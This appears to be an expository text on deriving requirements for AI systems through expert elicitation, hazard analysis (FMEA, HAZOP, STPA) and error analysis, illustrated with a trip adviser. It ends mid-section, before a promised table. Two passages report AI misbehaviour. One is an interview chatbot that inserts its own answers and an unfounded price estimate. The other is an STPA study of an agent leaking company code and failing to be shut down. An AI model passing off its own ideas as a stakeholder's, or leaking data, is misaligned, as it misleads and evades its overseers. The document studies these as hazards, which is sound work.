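# Deriving Requirements for AI Systems from Anticipated Failures, Observed Errors and Expert Elicitation

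## What it means to specify an AI system, and where requirements come from

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out what a system should do and writing it down precisely enough that people can build the system and check it. AI systems need this work as much as other software does, because anyone who trains a model, writes a prompt for one or judges its outputs has to know what counts as good behaviour. At the start of a project, much of that knowledge is missing or known only to other people. The main ways to obtain it are to ask experts, to anticipate how the system could fail, and to inspect the mistakes it makes. A vocabulary developed in the 1990s for ordinary software offers the easiest way to state what these methods should produce.

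### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed this vocabulary in a series of papers leading up to "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They start from the view that requirements concern the world around the machine. Zave puts this more strongly when describing the 1997 paper: for requirements, nothing but this environment matters. A requirement is a statement of what stakeholders want to be true once the system is in use. A specification is a statement of what the system must do so that the requirements are met. Domain assumptions, which link the two, are what the engineers take to be true of the system's surroundings, such as that pedestrians are visible.

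*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying. A programmer cannot implement this directly. The turnstile's computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when the visitor walks in, and it can lock the barrier but cannot make anyone pay. To get a specification, the engineer has to restate the requirement in terms of signals that the machine receives or controls. The engineer can do this by relying on two facts about turnstiles, that nobody gets in without first pushing the barrier and that nobody can push a locked barrier.

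A single relation connects the three kinds of statement:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D (which some authors write as K or E) stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The formula means that if the assumptions hold in the world and the machine meets its specification, then the requirements hold too. The statements must also be consistent with one another, since a contradiction would entail anything, including R.

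Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car that releases its own handbrake, an example small enough to work through in full.

- R: when the engine speeds up, the handbrake comes off.
- S: when the variable `motor.Regime` has the value "up", the controller sets `handBrakeCtrl` to "off".
- D: `motor.Regime` has the value "up" exactly when the engine really is speeding up, and the handbrake comes off exactly when `handBrakeCtrl` has the value "off".

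The engineer starts from S. The first assumption lets the engineer replace the reading of the variable with the behaviour of the engine, and the second lets the engineer replace the control value with the behaviour of the brake. The result is R.

The derivation is correct, but the car can still roll away. R was only a stand-in for something the driver cares about more, which is that the handbrake releases when, and only when, the driver wants to start. Linking the two requires a further assumption that the engine speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator. But an air conditioner also speeds up the engine when it switches on, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when the driver doesn't want to move. Van Lamsweerde notes that the engineer can either add an exception for the air conditioning or stop relying on engine speed and install a button.

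False assumptions of this kind have caused accidents. In September 1993 an aircraft landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its brakes did not work for nine seconds because the control system had not registered the landing. The plane ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements* recounts that the inquiry found the braking software had operated according to its specification. On van Lamsweerde's reading, the likely cause was an implicit assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. This assumption is false when a plane aquaplanes on a wet runway.

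Zave and Jackson's relation also defines when requirements work is finished. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains that, for a given R, this happens once the engineer has found a suitable D and S, and the rest is implementation. It is much less clear that anyone reaches this point with a system that learns its behaviour from data.

### Why the relation is hard to fill in for learned systems

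Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes audio. Documentation for the first can refer the programmer to the relevant part of the US tax code. Documentation for the second amounts to "Return the text spoken within the audio file," which doesn't help anyone decide how many misheard words are acceptable. Kästner argues that developers turn to machine learning because they do not know how to specify functions like this one. Prompting a large language model changes little, since the developer describes the task in ordinary language and hopes that the model interprets it as intended.

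More careful wording helps less than one might expect. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to define "pedestrian" for a system that must detect pedestrians. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. The white paper therefore replaces "pedestrian" with "person", which matches the intent but is very ambiguous, and the dictionary entry for "person" leads to "human". Each term is defined by a supposedly more basic one, without end. The white paper concedes that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, and that the wheelchair case might count as a plain error in the specification. It argues that the weakness matters most where machine learning is most useful, because the gap between the concept in the specification (a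 human) and the data the system receives (an array of pixels) is widest there.

One solution is to specify the function with examples. Delseny and colleagues hold that the dataset must count as part of the specification, and that in some cases data may be the only way to specify the function. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, agree that human categories need examples as well as rules, but deny that a training set can replace a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is finite, may not represent the inputs that the system will meet, and tends to include few of the rare cases where safety is at stake. By their weighted count, about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, no longer apply when a component has no specification.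 Delseny and colleagues also require the dataset to be complete, consistent and representative, like any other specification. This narrows the disagreement, because somebody still has to write down what a complete dataset would contain.

Learned components also change what it means to meet a specification. In ordinary software, a single wrong output is a bug. But developers expect a learned model to make occasional mistakes, so Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, propose measuring a failure rate for each kind of expected behaviour, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs or coping with extreme weather. This is sensible, but if S holds only most of the time, the substitution in the handbrake example no longer guarantees R. Van Lamsweerde warned that such arguments get much more complicated once requirements take the form "in at least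 X% of the cases".

The assumptions also cause trouble, because training introduces many that nobody wrote down. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated braking system that combines a learned pedestrian detector with a hand-written rule that applies the brakes. Safe crossing depends on both parts, on the stated assumption that the crossing is visible, and on unstated assumptions about how large pedestrians appear, what they wear and how the light falls. A system can satisfy R under the conditions D that its developers had in mind but violate it under other conditions, D′, that it should handle just as well. In a driving simulator, the braking system failed in scenarios with small children and in bad weather.

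After such a failure, the developers can change any of the three terms. They can retrain or redesign the system (a new S), restate what the stakeholders need (a new R), or make the limits of the domain explicit (a new D), for instance by excluding extreme fog. Changing D takes the least effort and is the easiest to abuse, because a written exclusion protects people only if someone also keeps the car off the road in extreme fog.

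Ordinary software has some of these problems too. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that software engineers routinely cope with weak and wrong specifications, and they see machine learning as making an old problem worse. It does so mainly by increasing the number of things that a specification leaves open.

### Underspecification, and a trip adviser

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in prompts as the omission of essential requirements, so that several inconsistent behaviours all count as valid. It gives the example of a travel assistant built on a large language model. The developer's prompt is fairly detailed. It sets the task (personalised recommendations, itineraries and tips), specifies a friendly, casual and enthusiastic tone, rules out handling bookings, and instructs the model to clarify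 ambiguous preferences, but it contains nothing about visas or the weather.

Suppose a user asks an AI system to plan a seven-day trip to China in July. Two possible replies give the same route through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai, but only one adds a reminder to check the entry rules. Both comply with the prompt, but a traveller who relies on the reply without the reminder may arrive at the border without a visa. Yang and colleagues cite a similar failure in an existing trip adviser, which caused chaotic experiences by not mentioning what travellers needed for the activities it suggested.

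In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement is that the traveller gets into the country. "Remind the user to check visa rules" is closer to a specification, and it meets the requirement only if users read the reminder and act on it. Writers on language models usually call both of these requirements. The older definitions allow this, since they treat a specification as a restricted kind of requirement, but using one word for both makes it easy to forget the assumption about users that connects them.

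Omissions matter more to a developer than to someone typing a single question. The person with the question needs one satisfactory answer and can ask again, while the developer's prompt has to work for every user who comes along. It is possible, of course, that developers leave things out because they do not care about them. Yang and colleagues consider it at least as likely that current practice hides the gaps. Developers typically start with a short prompt and trust the model to fill in the rest with common sense. When they see a bad output, they add an instruction. This exposes only a narrow slice of what the system can do, and certain requirements slip through easily:

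- A conditional requirement applies only to some inputs. Mentioning visas makes sense only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests with domestic trips will never miss it.
- Some violations are rare and serious, such as recommending a dangerous activity.
- Others are hard to see. An itinerary can read well while its sights lie too far apart to visit in a day.

The list also becomes outdated. Developers revise their prompts often and informally, and companies update their models, sometimes without announcement, so behaviour that a developer has already checked can change.

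### Where requirements come from

No single list of requirements is correct for the trip adviser, because a budget airline and a luxury tour operator would want different things from it. A developer can look for requirements in several places, each of which has a different prerequisite.

Expert elicitation requires people who know the domain. For the trip adviser, these might be travel agents or the staff who take calls from stranded customers. They can say what travellers need, which supplies R, and they know facts about travel that belong in D, such as that entry rules depend on the traveller's nationality. They can help before anyone has built anything.

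Anticipating failures requires a design, meaning a description of what the system will do, for whom and in what surroundings. Analysts then search for conditions that would lead to harm or loss. A structured search of this kind is called hazard analysis. In one form of it, obstacle analysis, analysts start from a goal and look for whatever could prevent it. If the goal is that the traveller can carry out the itinerary, the obstacles include a refused entry, a typhoon and a closed mountain road. This search should catch things like the air conditioner in the handbrake example.

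Inspecting errors requires a running system and inputs to run it on. In error analysis, people read the system's outputs, note what is wrong and group the faults into failure modes, the distinct ways in which the system fails. Each fault is a counterexample to D, S ⊨ R, but someone still has to work out which of the three terms is wrong. Error analysis of a braking system cannot start until there is a trained detector and a simulator or test track. A trip adviser can run as soon as its prompt is drafted, so its developers can read errors on the first day and may be tempted to skip the other methods.

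Prompts already in use are a fourth, unsystematic source of requirements. Yang and colleagues collected prompts from Anthropic, Google and popular custom versions of ChatGPT, and used a language model to extract the requirements in them. Developers need only access to such prompts to use this source. An advantage of these requirements is that somebody thought them worth including in a real application, but the reasons for them and the assumptions that made them sensible there are usually lost.

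These sources overlap in practice. The people who anticipate failures are often experts, and Yang and colleagues treat brainstorming about possible failures as a simulation of expert elicitation. The distinction is still worth keeping because recalling past cases, reasoning from a design and reading transcripts draw on different evidence.

A finished list of requirements can go into a prompt, a test suite or a training signal, and the same requirement takes a different form in each. In the trip adviser's prompt, the visa requirement becomes an instruction to remind users about entry rules when they plan a trip abroad. In a test suite, it becomes a set of travel requests and a validator, a program or language model that decides whether each reply meets the requirement. Some requests should be for domestic trips, where a visa reminder would be a mistake. For training, developers can turn requirements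 into examples. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* suggests collecting images of people in wheelchairs for a pedestrian detector and altering sunny images to look rainy. Such examples can also be used for testing. With a language model, developers can also score replies against a rubric, a set of checkable criteria, and train the model on the scores.

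## Eliciting requirements from experts

An analyst elicits requirements from experts by deciding whom to ask, questioning them, and turning their answers into requirements and domain assumptions. On a small project, the analyst is often the developer. Software engineers have studied the questioning in experiments since the 1980s and have found that experienced analysts do less well at it than one might expect.

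### Whom to ask, and how

The person who commissions a system is often not the one who knows how the work gets done. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. A scholar from the university's teaching centre set the vision and coordinated the requirements. The domain experts were the centre's consultants, whose job is to advise lecturers. A trip adviser needs a similar mix of the tour operator's manager, who can decide whether the system may recommend a competitor's hotel, and the agent who answers the phone, who knows which travellers get stuck at the border.

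Most elicitation happens in interviews. In a structured interview, the analyst works through a fixed list of questions. An open (or unstructured) interview is a conversation without a list, and a semi-structured one starts from a list but leaves room to follow up on the answers. In any of these, the analyst can ask the expert to walk through a concrete case, called a scenario. For example, the analyst might ask what the expert would check first for a family with a toddler that wants to spend a week in Beijing in July.

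Workshops help when each participant knows only part of the job or when participants disagree. The chatbot team interviewed several consultants, then held a workshop to sketch possible features as storyboards, and later wrote evaluation criteria with the experts.

Experts mostly answer the questions that analysts think of asking, so a checklist of topics is useful. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) offers one called PerSpecML, which groups 59 concerns into five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. Business owners, domain experts, designers, engineers and data scientists are meant to discuss the concerns together, using a diagram that shows how they relate. Villamizar and colleagues worry that teams concentrate on the model's accuracy and neglect plainer questions,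 such as where it will run, how fast it must be, and how much harm a false positive does compared with a false negative. For the trip adviser, the last question is whether an unnecessary visa reminder is worse than a missing one.

PerSpecML grew out of a catalogue of 45 concerns. Its developers revised it after trying it in two university courses, with practitioners, and in two case studies at a large Brazilian e-commerce company. Participants found it easier to use and more useful as it developed, and Villamizar and colleagues report that it revealed overlooked requirements. Ratings of usefulness are fairly weak evidence, though, because they don't measure how much the same people would have found with a shorter list or no list.

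What the analyst takes away from a session is rarely a requirement in finished form. Suppose a travel agent remarks that people with two passports always get caught out. The analyst can get several things from this:

- a domain assumption: entry rules depend on which passport the traveller uses
- a requirement: a traveller with two passports gets into the country
- a specification: the system asks which passport the user will travel on before it comments on visas
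- an open question: what should the system do if the user doesn't answer?

Experts can also supply examples for an AI system. The teaching consultants contributed "gold-standard" conversations, which the developers wanted for fine-tuning the model and as a reference for evaluating it.

### What makes an interview work

There is a fair amount of research on elicitation techniques, but few studies repeat one another. In *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, Dieste and Juristo (2011) identified 564 publications and extracted data from 26 of them, which contained 30 studies testing 43 techniques. With so little replication, they could not do a meta-analysis, so they looked for agreement between experiments that were similar enough to compare and arrived at 17 findings.

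Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, found that interviews were the most effective technique overall and that structured interviews did better than unstructured ones. Laddering, in which the analyst builds a hierarchy of concepts from the expert's answers, came close behind. Having the expert sort items into groups did worse, as did protocol analysis, in which the expert thinks aloud while working. The review covered only techniques for individuals, so it offers no evidence on workshops. Although interviews ranked highest, Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo, in *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection*, see a tendency to choose open interviews too often.

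To test how much an analyst needs to know about the subject, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, had 14 master's students in Madrid each hold two open interviews of up to 30 minutes. One was about a familiar topic (a text messaging app) and the other about an unfamiliar one (the control system of a battery recycling plant). After each interview, the students had 90 minutes to write a report. Two researchers who had studied the topics in detail played the client, answering questions fully but volunteering nothing. Three months later, after a 40-hour course in requirements engineering, 13 of the students repeated the exercise with two new topics, university enrolment (familiar) and stock trading (unfamiliar).

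The researchers scored each report against a checklist of 50 to 54 concepts, processes and requirements. These are the average shares that the students found:

| | Interviewee A (in English) | Interviewee B (in Spanish) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course, familiar topic | 28% | 48% |
| Before the course, unfamiliar topic | 25% | 51% |
| After the course, unfamiliar topic | 40% | 62% |
| After the course, familiar topic | 46% | 85% |

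A student who scored 25% on the battery plant, which had 51 items, found about 13 of them. Even with interviewee B, who knew every answer, untrained students missed about half of what there was to find. Different students also missed different things. One concept in the messaging app appeared in all 14 reports, while another appeared in only one.

When Aranda and colleagues analysed both rounds together, familiarity with the topic, which the experiment was designed to test, added 7.3 percentage points (p = 0.005). Training added 20.9 points, and having interviewee B instead of A added 26.7. The interviewee figure is hard to interpret because the students who interviewed B were native Spanish speakers using Spanish, while those who interviewed A used English, a second language for A and for nearly all of them. The training figure may partly reflect other changes, since the students had practised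 in the meantime and the topics were different. Still, the effect of training was about 2.9 times that of familiarity, and the effect of the interviewee about 3.7 times. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from an interviewing course or a second expert than from reading up on the travel industry.

Years of experience seem to help even less reliably. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 quasi-experiments with 124 participants, using the same messaging and battery topics. No kind of experience made a difference on the unfamiliar topic. On the familiar one, interviewing experience had a strong positive effect and general professional experience a moderate negative one. I would not rely on either result, since only seven people in the familiar-topic group reported two or more years of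 interviewing.

Aranda and colleagues review earlier experiments with similar findings. Among 54 professional analysts, years of experience had almost no correlation with the number of requirements they elicited (r = 0.075). In a 30-person experiment, novices who used structured interviews did better than experienced analysts who used unstructured ones.

### What experts leave out and interviewers miss

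Some of what an expert knows is tacit, meaning that the expert uses it without putting it into words. Shen, Singhal and Breaux note in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) that people can become less aware of how they think as they become more skilled. A travel agent who checks the expiry date of every passport out of habit may never mention the check, and a developer who doesn't know that some countries require six months' validity won't ask about it.

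An analyst who knows the field can overlook the same things as the expert. In a survey that Aranda, Dieste and Juristo cite, customers complained that such analysts made assumptions about customers' needs. In the Madrid experiment, interviews averaged about 24 minutes on familiar topics and 30 on unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with students filling in answers themselves when they knew the topic. Some researchers have therefore suggested adding someone who doesn't know the domain to the team. The talk *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Idea Generation* reports some support for this from one experiment, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the sample grew to 40 groups. Those groups were also brainstorming, where naive ideas are more welcome than in an interview.

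Interviewers also make many mistakes. Shen and colleagues used earlier research to compile a list of 14 common mistakes in framing questions and asking follow-up questions, such as using jargon, asking the interviewee for a solution, or letting an unclear answer pass. They had an analyst check 30 questions from real interviews about how people find flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The interviewers had at least two years of industry experience and had taken a course in interviewing. Yet the analyst judged that all 30 questions failed to explore alternatives, 27 were open to more than one interpretation, and 21 failed to draw out tacit knowledge. Judging individual questions this way is somewhat harsh, because no single question can pursue alternatives, hidden assumptions and contradictions at once, though the ambiguous wording is harder to excuse.

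### Language models as interviewers

Language models can conduct the interview or help a human do so. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot that conducted interviews itself, based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In 33 interviews, participants (mostly computer science students) read a description of a hair salon or a ski resort and played a stakeholder who needed new software. One version of the chatbot had a three-sentence prompt with instructions to "bombard" the stakeholder with questions but ask only one or two at a time. The other had detailed interview guidelines.

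The short prompt elicited 60.94% of the requirements fully and another 12.76% partly, though the two prompts did not differ significantly. Participants rated the chatbot as making about as many mistakes as students trained on common interview errors, but the share of requirements it elicited was not compared with that of human interviewers. The test was also easy in an important respect, because Korn and colleagues had derived their lists of 8 and 12 requirements from the same descriptions that the participants had just read. The chatbot therefore only had to extract information that the interviewee could look up, not tacit knowledge.

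Another problem in the transcripts is that the chatbot supplied some answers itself. When one participant didn't know how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, the chatbot wrote out the steps. A requirement obtained this way comes from the model, but an analyst reading the summary could easily take it for the stakeholder's own. In another interview, the chatbot estimated the price of the project with no basis. Korn and colleagues think such chatbots are mainly useful for first-round interviews with large numbers of stakeholders, with human analysts following up. That seems sensible, provided somebody marks which ideas the chatbot introduced.

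Shen and colleagues tested the second option, in which the model suggests follow-up questions to a human interviewer. With minimal guidance, GPT-4o's questions were statistically indistinguishable from the human interviewers' in relevance, clarity and informativeness. The researchers then told GPT-4o and a human analyst which mistake to avoid. Online raters compared 128 pairs of the resulting questions without knowing who had written which, and thought GPT-4o had avoided the mistake better in 87 (68%). They also rated its questions higher for relevance (4.4 against 3.5 out of 5), clarity (4.5 against 3.9) and informativeness (4.1 against 3.6).

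The new questions beat those of only one analyst, the raters had no training in interviewing, and nobody tried the questions on an interviewee. Avoiding several mistakes at once was also much harder. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to avoid all 14, only one of 30 questions did so by the model's own assessment, although 28 avoided at least 11. Today's models are far more capable and may well do better. Even the 2024 result suggests that a developer without interview training could easily get help by giving a model the list of mistakes and the expert's last answer, then asking it what to say next.

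### What expert time costs

Better questions help little if the experts have no time to answer them. Villamizar and colleagues warn that when nobody specifies the whole system, data scientists end up making most of the decisions. Experts who join after that can comment on outputs, but the data scientists have already made many of the choices behind them.

The chatbot project shows how hard it can be to keep experts involved even when they are colleagues. Szymanski and colleagues studied it for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 through interviews and 70.8 hours of observation. The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to design evaluation criteria because they knew too little about AI, and worried about their knowledge ending up in training data. The developers found workarounds for collecting example conversations. When the experts could not provide enough examples, the developers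 used data augmentation, creating more from existing material. They also divided the evaluation among experts, developers and a language model acting as judge.

The consultants kept going because they trusted their institution, sympathized with the project's aims and had the chance to shape a tool for their own community. A company that hires outside specialists by the hour can't count on any of these. The observer belonged to the only team studied, so we can't infer from the study how common such problems are. It still makes two practical recommendations, which are to teach experts enough about AI to take part and to get their clear consent for how the project will use what they contribute.

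HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, gives an idea of how much expert time elicitation can take at a large scale. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For 5,000 conversations, they produced 48,562 distinct criteria for judging a model's reply, or about 185 per physician. If each criterion took five minutes to write (an assumption, and probably a low one), writing them all would have taken about 4,000 hours. Most of the criteria apply to one conversation and reflect what its physician thought important there. Only 34 are "consensus" criteria, which cover especially important behaviour across many conversations. OpenAI applied these only where several physicians agreed that they fitted, which took additional physician time.

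## Anticipating failures with hazard analysis

Experts mostly report problems they have met or heard about. To find failures nobody has met yet, analysts can go through a system's design and ask at each point what could go wrong. Engineers have developed several procedures for doing this with dangerous systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, and most of them also work for a trip adviser. Each procedure produces a list of possible failures and includes a step for turning a failure into a requirement.

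### Premortems

The lightest version is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in the 2000s. Team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. The leader of the trip adviser team might announce that it is a year after launch and the company has withdrawn the product. One person writes that border guards turned back a family and a newspaper reported it. Another writes that a hiker followed a route that a landslide had closed. The exercise takes about an hour, but it produces only reasons for failure, which the team must then turn into requirements.

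Premortems rely on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington tested this in *Back to the Future* (1989) by varying whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the outcome was certain, while the shift from future to past made little difference. The leader of a premortem should therefore insist that the project *has* failed, not that it might. The experiment compared the explanations people gave and did not check whether the causes they named came true, so it does not support the 30% improvement in identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes that popular accounts often credit to prospective hindsight.

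Some AI companies already do something similar. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Some said they imagine best and worst cases, either by brainstorming freely or by using a list of questions written within the company. The procedures below are meant to make such brainstorming depend less on what happens to come to mind.

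### Obstacle analysis

Obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed for ordinary software, starts from a goal. An obstacle, in the notation that Bennaceur and colleagues use, is a condition O that implies the failure of the requirement:

O ⇒ ¬R

The analyst first negates the goal. If the goal is that the traveller sees a museum on the itinerary, the negation is that the traveller doesn't see it.

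The analyst then uses domain assumptions to look for conditions that would make the negation true. If the goal R depends on a condition N, then the absence of N is an obstacle, because R ⇒ N implies ¬N ⇒ ¬R. Suppose visitors can see the museum only if they have a ticket and arrive before the last admission. The obstacles are then that the traveller has no ticket or arrives too late. The analyst keeps asking why each obstacle might occur until the answers are concrete enough to act on. The traveller may have no ticket because the museum sells out days ahead, and may arrive late because the adviser underestimated the journey across the city.

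In the last step, the analyst resolves each obstacle, and this is where requirements appear. For the sold-out museum, there are several options:

- prevent the obstacle: the adviser tells the user to book before travelling
- limit the damage: the adviser suggests another sight nearby
- weaken the goal: the traveller sees the museum if tickets are available

Weakening the goal is sometimes the right way to handle an obstacle. In Bennaceur and colleagues' model of an automated braking system, emergency braking is an obstacle to the goal of smooth braking, but nobody would want to prevent it.

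### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. List the functions of each part, or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, identify the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
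4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. List the controls that could detect the failure and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that they are least likely to detect it.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

Rismani and colleagues applied this to text-to-image models. As part of their analysis, they considered whether each filter that prepares the training data could fail completely, work only partly, remove too much or do something unintended. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words or words that only certain social groups use. The model would then be less useful to artists from those groups.

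The same prompts work for the trip adviser. One of its functions is to tell travellers what they need to enter a country. The scores below are made up for illustration.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the visa requirement | Border guards turn the traveller away | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Gives the rules for the wrong passport | Border guards turn the traveller away | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
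| Covers the destination but not a transit country | The traveller misses a connecting flight | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Adds a visa reminder to a domestic trip | The traveller is slightly annoyed | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |

The omitted visa comes first. It happens because the prompt does not mention entry rules, and the only control is customer complaints, which arrive after the holiday has gone wrong. In step 7, the cause leads to a requirement: "When a trip crosses a border, the reply tells the traveller to check the entry rules for their passport." The weak control leads to a set of test requests for trips abroad. These changes leave severity at 8, since being turned away is just as bad as before, but if they bring occurrence down to 2 and detection to 4, the new risk priority number is 8 × 2 × 4 = 64.

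A well-known flaw of the risk priority number is that it can be the same for a grave failure and a minor one. Suppose the adviser recommends a hike that could kill someone, which the team scores 10 × 2 × 5, and often prints the wrong currency symbol, which the team scores 2 × 10 × 5. Both come to 100. The product has no clear meaning because the scores are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

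In real analyses, a severe failure can rank below a milder one. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analysed a car's collision avoidance system using scores from 1 to 5. An attacker posing as a measuring device got the highest severity score but a risk priority number of only 15 (5 × 1 × 3). Erroneous sensor signals, with a severity of 3, got 48 (3 × 4 × 4). The paper's detection scale, as printed, is also reversed, giving the highest score to failures that existing controls will very probably catch. In 2019, the car industry's FMEA handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table that considers severity first. A small team can get much of the benefit by sorting its failures by severity and using the other scores to break ties.

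### HAZOP guide words

Step 2 of FMEA gives analysts little help in thinking of failure modes, but a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives more. Chemical engineers invented HAZOP to check a plant's plans pipe by pipe. Analysts combine a quantity, such as flow, with each guide word on a short list. "No flow" suggests a blocked pipe, and "reverse flow" suggests a failed valve. Sulaman and colleagues note that the team usually has five or six analysts from different disciplines, with a leader.

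For the trip adviser, the team might take the entry advice in a reply and apply these guide words:

- **No:** the reply leaves out the entry rules.
- **More:** it lists the rules for every nationality, and the traveller overlooks the relevant line.
- **Part of:** it mentions the visa but not how long the passport must remain valid.
- **As well as:** it adds a vaccination rule that does not exist.
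- **Reverse:** it tells a traveller who needs a visa that they don't need one.
- **Other than:** it gives the rules for another passport.
- **Late:** it mentions the visa after the user has paid for the flights.

For each deviation that seems credible, the team works out the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards are too weak, the team records an action, which becomes a requirement. "Reverse" is probably worse than "no", because a traveller who is told nothing about visas may still look them up, whereas one who is told that no visa is necessary has a reason not to. The "reverse" failure did not appear in the FMEA table and needs a separate requirement, such as "The system does not tell a traveller that they need no visa unless it links to an official source that confirms it."

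### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Analysts use FMEA and HAZOP to look for parts or quantities that deviate from the design. But an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended, as in the Warsaw landing. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from 2004 onwards with such cases in mind. It treats accidents as failures of control, where a controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. The visa example can illustrate all four steps of the method.

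**Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. Besides injuries, these can include losses of fairness and reputation, as in *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics. For the trip adviser, one loss is that a traveller loses a holiday and the money for it. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Here the hazard is that a traveller books a trip abroad without knowing the entry rules.

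Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that travellers must know the entry rules before they book a trip abroad. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) calls such constraints safety requirements. STPA therefore yields a requirement in its first step, before the analyst has looked at how the system works. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it is still a requirement (R) rather than a specification (S), because the adviser cannot directly control what travellers know. The remaining steps lead to a specification.

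The analyst **models the control structure** by drawing the controllers, the actions each one uses to influence something else, and the feedback it receives. The product team influences the language model through the prompt. The model influences the traveller through its advice and gets feedback from the traveller's messages. The call-centre staff hear from stranded customers. The drawing may already expose a gap, such as a missing connection between the call centre and the product team.

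**Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Applied to the advice on entry rules, these are:

- The adviser doesn't give it.
- It gives it wrongly, for example for another passport.
- It gives it too late, after the user has booked.
- It stops too soon. It covers the first destination, for example, but says nothing when the user adds a second country.

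The analyst then identifies loss scenarios, which describe why each unsafe action might happen. The user may never have said which passport they hold. The model may treat entry rules as settled once it has mentioned them. A government may have changed its rules after the model was trained, and the call-centre staff who have heard about the change may have nobody to report it to.

These scenarios lead to a finished requirement for the software:

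> Before presenting an itinerary that crosses a border, the system asks which passport the traveller will use, unless the user has already said, and links to the official entry rules for every country on the route. It repeats this whenever the passport or route changes.

They also lead to a requirement for the company to have its call-centre staff report every refused entry to the product team. A careful analyst could have reached both requirements through FMEA, but checking for timing problems and missing feedback is a routine part of STPA.

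Many AI products have few controllers to analyse. Hong and colleagues examined an assistant that recommends hiking trails and found little beyond its prompt and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards. They used the second step to design new controllers with a language model's help, considering measures to prevent a hazard, make it less likely, stop it from causing a loss, or make the loss less severe. One idea was a monitoring dashboard. In the third and fourth steps, they realised this was naive because nothing ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard or keep looking after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

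Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a language-model agent that might leak an AI company's code while helping with its research. One control action was shutting the agent down. The responsible team could fail to do this during a leak, do it when there was no leak, do it too late, or keep the agent off for too long. Mylius traced a late shutdown partly to the company's conflicting goals of security and fast research, which an analysis of the model alone would not have revealed. The study is a demonstration that follows one of 18 hazards and a handful of unsafe control actions, and it does not compare the results with what experts would have found in an ordinary workshop.

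### What the methods find

The clearest comparison comes from Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from one accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, and each group used a different method on each. The averages were:

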